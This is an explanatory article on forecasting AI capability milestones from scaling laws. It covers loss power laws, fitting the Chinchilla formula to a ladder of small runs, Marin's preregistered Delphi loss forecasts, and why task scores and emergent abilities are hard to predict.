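# Predicting AI capability milestones from scaling trends

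## What is being forecast, and what it would mean for the path not to matter

AI systems improve in regular ways as developers train them with more computation, and forecasters extend these trends to estimate what later systems will be able to do. Companies want such estimates before they commit money to a large training run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also says that having some sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment. All forecasters who use this method assume that future systems, whatever data, design or company produces them, will resemble the systems already measured closely enough for the trend to continue. How safe that assumption is depends on exactly what the forecaster claims.

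### Pretraining, loss and compute

Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. During pretraining, developers feed it text cut into short pieces, called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training is all the training after this stage, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes rewarded behavior more likely.

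The usual measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it did not train on. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so a higher probability means a lower loss. A model that always assigns the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of one bit per token, and one that always assigns it a probability of one quarter has a loss of two bits.

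A small change in loss can accompany a large change in skill. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 (a language model OpenAI announced in 2020), gives examples. A model that has learned only how often letters and spaces occur cuts its error from 8 bits per character to around 5, but its output is still gibberish. A model that learns to follow a woman's name with "she" rather than "he" cuts its error by less than 0.02 bits per character, because the mistake affects one letter in a long sentence.

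Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at roughly six operations per parameter per training token. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The same researchers trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law: multiply the scale by some factor, and the loss always shrinks in the same proportion. For models of size N with ample data, their fit was

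$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, which is about 0.95. Ten doublings, which make the model about a thousand times larger, bring the loss down to some 59% of its starting value. For compute the exponent was smaller still, about 0.050, so on this formula halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times as much compute, or roughly a million times.

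The loss cannot fall to zero, since nobody can predict every next word of a text, and later fits therefore add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of such a scaling law:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

C stands for compute, model size or data, and A and α are positive constants. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the value that the loss approaches as C grows without limit. Only the excess above L∞ follows the power law. If L∞ were 1.7 and a model's loss were 2.0, further scaling could reduce the loss by at most 0.3. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the excess loss falls along a straight line, which makes it easy to extrapolate and easy to extrapolate too far. The slope can change from one experimental regime to another, and the book-length treatment just quoted describes the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

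### Stating a milestone that can be resolved

People who ask about the future of AI usually want to know whether a system will write software or do research, not what its loss will be. A benchmark measures part of such an ability numerically, using a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers call these downstream tasks to distinguish them from text prediction. A capability milestone is a stated level of performance on a stated task under stated conditions.

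The meaning of a benchmark score depends largely on the conditions under which it was obtained. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, after being shown five worked examples. It scored 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, without any examples. For a set of grade-school mathematics problems, OpenAI disclosed that it had included part of the benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's training data. It omitted BIG-bench from its results because portions of that benchmark had been accidentally included in the training data.

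The number of attempts matters just as much. The chapter *Scaling Laws* cites work in which the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds rose in proportion to the logarithm of k. Even a weak system with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. Money can pay for more attempts or for longer computation on each one. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises, but does not settle, the possibility that a single $100,000 query could solve a research problem that a $100 query could not. A milestone without a cost limit would leave open whether such a result counts.

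Take "AI can do research". The table shows one invented way to make it resolvable.

| Element | A version that can be resolved | What could happen if it stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer the central question of 40 unpublished machine-learning studies from their raw data | A summary of the literature might pass as research |
| Success rate | Expert reviewers who do not know the source accept at least 20 of the 40 answers | One striking success might settle the matter |
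| Attempts | One submission per study | Someone might pick the best of a thousand tries |
| Tools | A coding environment, no internet access, no human help after the start | A human colleague might do the hard part |
| Cost limit | $1,000 of computing per study | Only a rich laboratory could reproduce the result |
| Date or scale | By the end of 2028, or by the first model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP | The forecast would never fall due |

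Some forecasters measure capability by task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A time-horizon forecast also needs the other entries in the table, since a model's horizon at 50% success is a poor guide to its performance at 99%.

### Three claims about the path

A recipe is a fixed choice of data mix, architecture (the arrangement of the model's parts), optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and training schedule. The path is everything about how developers built a system other than its scale, including the recipe, the order of training, the random seed and all later training stages. The endpoint is the system's capability at a given scale. Path independence is the claim that one can predict the endpoint from scale or loss without knowing the path. People defend at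 least three versions of this claim.

The most modest claim, the within-recipe claim, is that forecasters can predict a larger run from smaller ones that use the same recipe. They test it with a scaling ladder, a series of models trained with the same recipe and increasing compute. Most published scaling laws go no further than this claim because, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, researchers typically hold architecture and training data constant when studying them. The claim has passed hard tests. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than the largest model in the 2020 study, and its loss still followed the trend.

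If a large run uses the ladder's recipe and misses the predicted loss by more than a margin stated beforehand, it refutes the claim for that recipe. But OpenAI says the power law holds for "properly-trained" models, so a forecaster can always say that a disappointing run was not properly trained. Sometimes this will be true. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on practical experience of training models, lists five things that must all work before scale helps, from the training objective to the computing infrastructure. For the test to be fair, the forecaster therefore has to state in advance what would count as a faulty run.

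The stronger, cross-recipe claim is that models of equal loss, or of equal compute, have equal capabilities whatever recipe produced them. Some choices do seem to make little difference. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and saw only slight changes in loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that loss predicted performance on downstream tasks across more than 30 models, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. But all of those models shared the same training text, tokenizer and architecture, so the experiment did not test the harder part of the claim, that models of equal loss have equal capabilities even when those differ.

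The main reason to doubt that the path doesn't matter is data. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, clear scaling laws exist only for model size, the amount of data from a fixed distribution, and loss on that distribution. A model trained on raw web text must learn forum styles and celebrity gossip before it learns any advanced mathematics, but a much smaller model can learn the mathematics from a curated dataset. The essay also notes that good models often find mathematical text easier to predict than a stranger's blog. Losses are therefore comparable only when measured on the same test text. Two models with equal loss on that text would refute the claim that the path doesn't matter if their scores on a named task differed by more than the scores of two runs of a single recipe.

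The equal-compute form is harder to defend than the equal-loss form. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes past gains to better algorithms as well as to compute, although compute contributed more, so a newer recipe can perform better with the same compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that many past improvements reduced the loss by more at larger scale, so two recipes can perform equally on small runs but differ on large ones. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, proposes treating "compute" as an abstract quantity of work done by the model, separate from how efficiently a developer delivers that work. This may well preserve the scaling law, but it does not help a forecaster who knows only how many operations a rival has paid for.

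The final, field-wide claim is that trends across all developers predict when a milestone will be reached, whoever builds the system. Hans Moravec, a robotics pioneer, made a forecast of this type decades ago from the falling price of computing. *The Scaling Hypothesis* summarises his forecast as saying that affordable compute would allow insect-level prototypes by the 2010s and the first sub-human systems in the 2020s. He named no company or algorithm. A missed milestone counts against such a forecast if the spending and hardware trends it assumed have continued. Whether the choice of developer matters is harder to test, because nobody can rerun history without a particular laboratory. The nearest substitute is to check whether a trend fitted to some developers predicts the results of others, and whether rivals reach the same milestone within a short time of one another.

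Each claim is broader than the last, but they can fail independently. The field-wide trend could hold even if recipes differ a great deal, provided many developers copy whatever works best. If investment fell sharply, the forecast dates could be wrong even though every laboratory's ladder was accurate.

### Whether the forecasts can fail

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a hypothesis is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) traces the idea to a logical asymmetry. No number of black ravens proves the claim that all ravens are black, but a reproducible finding of ravens of another colour refutes it.

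Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, apply this test to the idea that more compute brings more cognitive ability, which they split into two hypotheses. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on unseen data falls as a power law of compute. It is plainly falsifiable, because the loss could stop falling as compute rises. They also find it uninteresting, because people care about scaling laws in the expectation that lower loss will bring greater ability. Without that link, a broken power law would matter little. *How scaling changes model behavior*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, likewise says that "scaling works" means only that the loss keeps going down.

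The strong scaling hypothesis adds that new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls. Following earlier work, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call an ability emergent if it appears sharply and at a point nobody could easily have predicted. This unpredictability makes the hypothesis unscientific. The claim "larger models will gain new abilities" doesn't specify which abilities or at what scale, so it has the same logical form as "somewhere there is a white raven". Although a single success would confirm it, no failure counts against it, because the ability may always appear in the next model.

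The objection applies to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which extended the loss curve from GPT-3's 1.73 to about 1.24 for a hypothetical successor with a thousand times the compute. Its author then asked what such a model could do, and wrote that he did not know and knew of nobody who did. The terms "strong" and "weak" have a different sense there, and concern whether scaling up one simple design is enough or researchers must still invent the parts piece by piece.

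Still, "uninteresting" seems too harsh for the weak version. If loss predicts task scores, the power law supplies half of a capability forecast. There is some evidence for the other half, the link from loss to task scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports smooth S-shaped curves on tasks that earlier researchers had classed as emergent.

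A forecast that names the ability and the scale in advance escapes the main objection, and such forecasts exist. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its predictions were accurate for most of them, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. A forecaster outside the company had predicted that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, and it scored 86.4% (*Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*). Whether that seven-point miss refutes the forecast depends on its margin of error, which a point estimate alone does not include.

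Both cases also leave much still to be predicted. OpenAI left the 15 hardest HumanEval problems out of its forecast, because nobody can estimate a success rate from small models that never succeed. Those are the problems on which a new ability would show. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports that it only fitted a curve to the tasks that display emergence and was still far from predicting them. Fitting a curve after the results are known is a test only in a backtest, where the forecaster uses the older or smaller models alone and then compares the prediction with the known result.

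Conditions attached to a forecast can also weaken it. The MMLU prediction assumed that GPT-4 would contain no significant algorithmic advance, but OpenAI published neither the model's training compute nor its method, so outsiders could not check that assumption. Forecasts tied to a calendar date avoid this problem, but they depend on how much developers choose to spend. A single miss is evidence against only that one forecast. Popper gave no weight to single occurrences that nobody can reproduce, and developers rarely repeat their largest training runs. A long record of forecasts made by the same method tests that method better than any one forecast does.

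Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object to how ability is measured, and naming the ability being forecast does not answer that objection. Human test scores are meaningful because people who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others. Commentators have credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150, but the two philosophers consider the figure meaningless because nobody has shown that the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. A forecast of a benchmark score could therefore be exactly right even if the model lacked the ability that the benchmark's name suggests. They recommend that researchers register hypotheses and a varied set of metrics in advance, which guards against picking a flattering metric afterwards but cannot make a test valid. The objection is weakest when the test is itself a task people want done, such as repairing faults in working software, because the faults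 are repaired whatever ability we attribute to the system. The two philosophers themselves grant that ability ultimately shows in reliable success in action.

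## Predicting the loss of a large training run from small ones

To test the within-recipe claim on a large run, a developer chooses a recipe, uses it to train a series of small models of increasing size, tunes the training settings at each size, fits a law to the losses, extrapolates it to the planned run, and compares the forecast with the actual loss. The best recent forecast of this kind came within a fraction of a percent. But an error in an early step may not show until the final comparison, and a small percentage error in loss can correspond to a large error in other terms.

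### Choosing a recipe and training the ladder

A setting that suits a small model may ruin a large one, so the recipe for a ladder of runs must be a set of rules that produce a full training configuration for any compute budget. A well-documented example is Delphi, a suite of models released in 2026 by the open-development project Marin. According to the model card for one of the smaller runs, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the recipe combines the architecture of Qwen 3 (a family of openly available models) with a mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, rises during the first 10% of training and falls to zero during the last 20%, however long the run is. A run with ten times as many training tokens uses roughly half the learning rate.

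Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that even the method for choosing the settings is part of the recipe. The fitted constants depend on all these choices, so a developer who changes any of the choices needs a new ladder of small runs.

Delphi's budgets run from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. At each of the lower budgets, Marin trained models of several sizes, a setup called an isoFLOP grid. On the same budget, a larger model trains on less text. One run at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP had 6.7 billion parameters but only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. The largest model in the suite had 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens, or about 25 tokens per parameter, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. At a fixed budget, loss is higher for very small models because they lack capacity, and for very large ones because they train on too little text. The loss therefore forms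 a U when plotted against model size, and the lowest point marks the best size for that budget.

### The loss law

The formula that most forecasters fit to such a grid is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, which would remain even with unlimited text. The third term is the extra loss that comes from limited text, which would remain even in an unlimited model. The fit supplies the five constants E, A, B, a and b. With a = 0.35, for example, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 22% and leaves the other two unchanged. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, credit the formula to Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), although it is better known as the Chinchilla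 law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022.

The U-shaped grid helps the fit separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. If a developer saved money by training every model on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, and a = b, the two reducible terms would merge into (A + B/20ᵃ)/Nᵃ, and no number of these runs would be enough to determine A and B separately. The fit might predict larger runs well at the same ratio, but it would give no basis for predicting a run at a different ratio or for choosing the ratio.

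To forecast the loss from compute alone, the developer has to decide how to divide a budget C between parameters and tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, C = 6ND. The number of tokens is then D = C/(6N), and the reducible loss depends only on N:

$$L - E = A N^{-a} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{b}$$

The first term falls as the model grows and the second rises. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

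$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}} = \frac{bB}{D^{b}}$$

At that point 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more text. Substituting D = C/(6N) once more and solving for N shows how both quantities should grow:

$$N \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}$$

Raising N to the power −a then gives the first term of the reducible loss as a power of C. The condition at the minimum makes the second term a fixed multiple of the first, so the whole reducible loss follows the same power:

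$$L - E \propto C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

The exponent ab/(a+b) is always smaller than both a and b, because added compute has to be divided between increasing the parameters and increasing the tokens. If a and b are equal, the exponent is half of either, and N and D should each grow as the square root of compute. A run with 300 times the compute would then have about 17 times the parameters and 17 times the tokens.

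### Why two early laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers followed this advice. GPT-3's size and compute imply that it was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) then found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, which meant that models from the preceding years had been trained on far too little text.

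*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers later traced the gap to three choices of method: which parameters to count, how long to warm up the learning rate, and whether to tune the optimiser separately at each scale. All three matter most for small models. The layer that converts a model's internal state into probabilities over its vocabulary holds about 6% of the parameters in Delphi's 6.7-billion-parameter model but under 3% in the 25-billion one, and the share grows as models shrink. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one. Once researchers corrected for these choices, Kaplan's approach gave the same answer as Hoffmann's.

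Kaplan's law had nevertheless predicted GPT-3's loss well. A law can forecast a run's loss and still give bad advice about how to spend the budget, because loss hardly changes with model size near the optimum. Such errors persist. One of Hoffmann's methods fits a parabola to the losses at each budget and takes its lowest point as the best model size. Under the loss law, however, the curve is the sum of a falling and a rising exponential in the logarithm of N, not a parabola. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that the method gives biased answers even on noiseless synthetic data. Applying it to published data for Meta's Llama 3, they estimate a misallocation equivalent to 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $1.4 million. With a compute exponent of 0.175, losing that much compute would raise the reducible loss by only about 1%, which would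 be hard to notice in a loss forecast.

### Tuning each rung

Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. The developer should tune them at each scale so that each small run reaches the lowest loss the recipe can achieve at that scale. Otherwise the fitted curve reflects how well each model was tuned as well as how large it was.

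Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, measured how much hyperparameter tuning affects these predictions. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, validated them at 67 to 134 million and tested them at 268 million. At every scale they trained models with many randomly chosen combinations of hyperparameters, then estimated what they would have found with fewer. With 4 combinations per scale, no law was visible. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably because poorly tuned runs added too much noise. With 64, the law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

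Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. This need not conflict with the explanation of the Kaplan–Hoffmann gap, since that dispute was about how to divide a compute budget, while the new experiment measured how well the laws predicted loss. Reducing the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it.

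Small models need so much tuning because fewer settings work for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. If the combinations are independent draws, a researcher who tries four of them on the smallest model has a 28% chance of finding one that good, and sixteen tries raise the chance to 73%. On the larger model, four tries already give 73%. A lightly tuned series of models will therefore tend to have losses that are too high for the smallest models and nearly right for the largest. This makes the fitted slope too steep on average and the forecast for the large run too optimistic.

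The number of hyperparameters that really affect the result also falls with size. Lourie and colleagues estimate this effective number, γ, from the shape of the distribution of losses, and find that it drops to one as models grow. If a researcher tries M random combinations, the distance from the best setting to the nearest trial shrinks roughly as M to the power −1/γ. The loss near its minimum rises with the square of that distance, so the expected error shrinks as

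$$\varepsilon \sim M^{-2/\gamma}$$

Doubling the number of trials cuts the error by three quarters when γ = 1, but by less than a third when γ = 4. A different way of specifying the hyperparameters might change how γ depends on scale. None of the many formulas tried for how the best settings shift from one scale to the next worked consistently.

The models that need the most tuning also take the least compute to train. When parameters and data grow together, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. All 256 trials on the smallest rung use less than half a percent of the compute of that single run. The number of trials should also depend on a rung's position, because an error at either end of the ladder tilts the fitted line, and so the forecast, more than an error near the middle. Lourie and colleagues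 derive an allocation of trials from these considerations but leave carrying it out to future work.

Nobody can afford even four trials of the final run, so developers use rules to extrapolate its settings from smaller runs. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives a fitted formula for a 535-billion-parameter model that Marin trained in 2026. In the formula, the learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of tokens and the cube root of the model's width. If such a rule fails, the run can miss its predicted loss even though the loss law was right. Simple rules probably work as often as they do because large models tolerate imperfect settings.

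### Extrapolating past the ladder

Suppose a developer has done all of this and the true exponents are a = b = 0.35, which makes the compute exponent 0.175. E is 1.8, and the best model on the top rung has a loss of 2.2, of which 0.4 is reducible. The planned run has 300 times as much compute. Since 300 to the power 0.175 is about 2.7, the reducible loss should fall from 0.4 to 0.147 and the total loss to 1.947.

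Suppose the fitted exponent is 10% too low, at 0.1575. The forecast for the reducible loss is then 0.163, about 10% too high, but the forecast for the total loss is 1.963, only 0.8% too high. The error in the total is smaller because the 1.8 that scale cannot remove makes up most of both the forecast and the true total.

An error in E is harder to detect. A rival law might have E = 1.7, a reducible loss of 0.5 on the top rung and an exponent of 0.1495. Over a ladder covering a hundredfold range of compute, the two laws agree to within 0.3%, and ordinary scatter between runs could easily hide the difference. At 300 times the top rung's compute they differ by 1.8%, and the gap keeps widening towards a loss of 0.1, the difference between their values of E.

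Lourie and colleagues found this problem in practice. They drew several independent samples of 128 runs each at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data but diverged farther out, and their estimates of the irreducible loss, E, varied greatly. Lourie and colleagues therefore warn against long extrapolation from small models, although their own best-tuned laws had held for models about eight times larger than any in the fit. Longer extrapolations depend more on E, which a series of small runs cannot determine well until the loss begins to flatten out at its largest models.

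The irreducible loss can even affect which of two designs is predicted to do better. The same team compared placing normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network, before each block of the model ("pre-norm") and after it ("post-norm"). When each design had its own fitted irreducible loss, post-norm seemed to overtake pre-norm somewhere beyond the tested sizes, but pre-norm stayed ahead when the two laws shared one value. The team preferred pre-norm because it did better near the tested sizes, where the laws are most reliable, and because it was easier to tune.

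Leaving out the floor, E, is worse than estimating it badly. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits laws to the loss on mathematical text after a later stage of training, using runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and holding out those at 10²¹ and 10²². It offers a straight line on logarithmic axes as an alternative to the law with a floor, but notes that the line predicts too low a loss at very large compute. In the example above, a line with the correct slope at the top rung would give 1.835 instead of 1.947. Removing the largest rungs from the fit also makes the paper's predictions for the held-out runs worse.

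The standard formula has limits of its own. Bryant and Liu list three. As the quantity of text approaches zero, the predicted loss goes to infinity, whereas a model that guesses uniformly among 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of only 10.37 (the natural logarithm of 32,000). A larger model is always better under the formula, though in reality a model that is too large for its data can overfit, doing worse on new text as it memorises the old. And the formula does not distinguish fresh text from repeated text, which matters to developers who run short of data. Their replacement, with the constants relabelled here, is

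$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{T^{b}} + \frac{G\,N^{g}}{D^{d}}$$

L₀ is the loss of the guessing model, T counts all tokens seen including repeats, and D now counts only unique ones. The last term represents overfitting. When h is small and there is plenty of fresh text, the formula reduces to the familiar law.

Bryant and Liu compared the formulas by refitting them to five published sets of language-model runs, holding out roughly the tenth of each set with the most compute. The standard law's typical error was about 2% on two sets, 4% on a third and 9 to 10% on the others. Some of these sets include runs with heavily repeated text or far more text per parameter than is efficient, so they are harder tests than a single well-proportioned run. Across these sets and Bryant and Liu's own experiments on images, physics and children's stories, the new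 formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. Caballero and colleagues propose a still more flexible formula and also report considerably better extrapolation. Because forecasters can choose among several respectable formulas, they have good reason to publish their choice before the large run finishes.

### Comparing the forecast with the result

Marin fitted a scaling law to the smaller models in its Delphi suite and used it to register a forecast, in advance, of the final loss of the 10²³ FLOP run. The fit excluded the runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, so the largest run it included used 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one three-hundredth of the target. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. Marin repeated some of the held-out runs with different random seeds, so readers can compare forecast errors with the variation due to chance. It also used the smaller models to forecast task scores,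 a separate step with its own errors.

Delphi's success is consistent with the warning from Lourie and colleagues because the two teams fitted their predictions to very different sets of small runs. Some of Delphi's smaller runs had billions of parameters, while the largest model in the other team's fits had 34 million. Larger models have losses closer to the floor, which makes the floor easier to estimate. Delphi's result is still a single long extrapolation with a single recipe, so it does not show how often another team would do as well.

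Marin's next prediction was less accurate. It was for a mixture of experts, an architecture in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, in this case 16 billion of 129 billion. The team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before the run, which again used about 10²³ FLOP (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the actual loss was within 1% of the prediction, a difference of up to 0.023.

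The next model, with 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion of them per token and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 25 times the compute of either earlier run. Marin again published a predicted loss, and in early September 2026, a few weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was consistent with the team's predictions. Dial reports that pretraining finished on 5 November. His chart of the training loss marks an update to the data mix, a second data phase and two increases in the length of text that the model reads at once. Such changes complicate the comparison, since training loss can fall simply because the new text is easier to predict. A fair forecast must either include the planned changes or predict the loss on test text that stays the same throughout.

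### What a small percentage error means

The worked example can help judge these percentages. The last column of the table shows how much more compute would be needed, under the true law, to lower the loss from the higher of the two figures to the lower.

| Source of the error in the example | Error in total loss | Error in reducible loss | Equivalent difference in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent wrong by 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 1.2 times |
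| Exponent 10% too low | 0.8% | 10% | 1.8 times |
| Rival law with E = 1.7 | 1.8% | 23% | 4.5 times |
| Straight line with no floor | 5.8% | 76% | about 3,800 times |

A forecaster who predicted no improvement over the top rung would miss the total loss by only 13%. Any sensible forecast will therefore have a small percentage error, so it is fairer to compare the error with the improvement being predicted. Delphi's result is still impressive by that standard. If its constants resembled those in the example, an error of 0.2% would be about 1.5% of the improvement, and the law's exponent must have been close to right over a 300-fold range of compute. An error of 1% is much weaker evidence, since it would correspond to a factor of two in compute.

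Neither result determines the irreducible loss. Two laws with different irreducible losses can both pass near a single new point, then diverge again at the next large increase in compute. An accurate forecast for one recipe also does not carry over to another. Hall puts the theoretical speed-up of the mixture-of-experts recipe over the original Delphi recipe at 6.7 times (3.6 times on the hardware that Marin used). If a new recipe needed 6.7 times less compute for the same loss, the old law in the example would overestimate its reducible loss by about 40%. The error in total loss would be only 2.2%, or about 0.04, and a forecaster could not tell from the percentage alone whether that gap mattered for any task.

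## From loss to performance on a task

Marin predicted the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, but the smaller Delphi models' test scores gave almost no indication of what that model would be able to do. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford University tested all the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved between 0.5% and 2% of the problems, while the 10²³ FLOP model solved 25.9%. To predict such a score, forecasters need to relate it to a quantity that changes smoothly with compute.

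### How steady progress can look sudden

Many tasks are chains of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and it never repairs a mistake. It then completes the task with probability pⁿ. For a 50-step task, a per-step reliability of 0.90 gives a success rate of 0.5%, while 0.99 gives 61% and 0.999 gives 95%.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 200 steps |
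|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above it. If each tenfold cut in errors took the same multiple of compute, errors per step plotted against compute on logarithmic axes would form a straight line. The success rate on whole 50-step tasks would stay near zero, rise sharply, and then level off near 100%. The rise comes later for longer tasks.

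The algebra suggests a remedy. Write ε for the error rate per step, 1 − p, and s for the success rate on the whole task. When ε is small,

$$-\ln s = -n \ln(1-\varepsilon) \approx n\,\varepsilon$$

If ε falls as a power of compute, so does −ln s, even though s itself rises abruptly. Forecasters therefore often fit power laws to the negative logarithm of a score. No actual test follows the formula exactly, because real systems sometimes correct their mistakes and some steps are harder than others.

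Two practical problems remain. First, low success rates are hard to measure. A model that solves 0.5% of problems has a 61% chance of solving none in a test of 100, so it will often get the same score as a model ten times worse. Second, near the jump, a small error in forecasting per-step reliability becomes a large error in forecasting task success. If the forecast reliability is 0.995 and the true value is 0.99, the predicted success rate on the 50-step task is 78% and the actual rate is 61%.

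### The dispute over emergent abilities

These sudden, unpredictable gains are usually called emergent abilities, after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022). On some arithmetic tests, for example, models scored near zero up to a certain size, and larger models scored well above zero.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that researchers create many of these jumps by their choice of metric. When a test gives credit only for an exactly correct sum, a model's score is in effect the product of its chances of getting each digit right. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the task occasionally succeeded.

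This explains the jumps well, but it isn't enough to forecast a milestone. Partial credit shows that a small model is making progress on a task it still fails, but not when the model will succeed, and a customer who needs a correct sum can't use one with only four of its five digits right. The forecaster still has to convert the smooth measure into the score that defines the milestone, and that conversion magnifies any error in the smooth forecast.

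OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contains evidence both for and against the predictability of task performance. OpenAI predicted the model's loss on its internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. For the coding forecast that it registered in advance, it extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate. This average followed a smooth trend, but OpenAI warned that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale. The report also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds even when the outcome went the other way. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 got nearly all of it right. Extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline, and giving partial credit would not obviously have prevented that error.

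### Where multiple-choice tests lose their predictability

Performance on multiple-choice tests is also hard to forecast, and chains of steps cannot fully explain why, because each question needs only a single answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve benchmarks to look for the point at which predictability disappears.

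A multiple-choice score starts from the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The evaluator turns the logarithm into a probability and divides it by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options' shares add up to one. The evaluator then marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

For every question, the researchers measured how strongly each of these quantities correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used the log-probability. Converting the log-probability to a plain probability did not change the rank correlations. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the available answers cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and marking answers right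 or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

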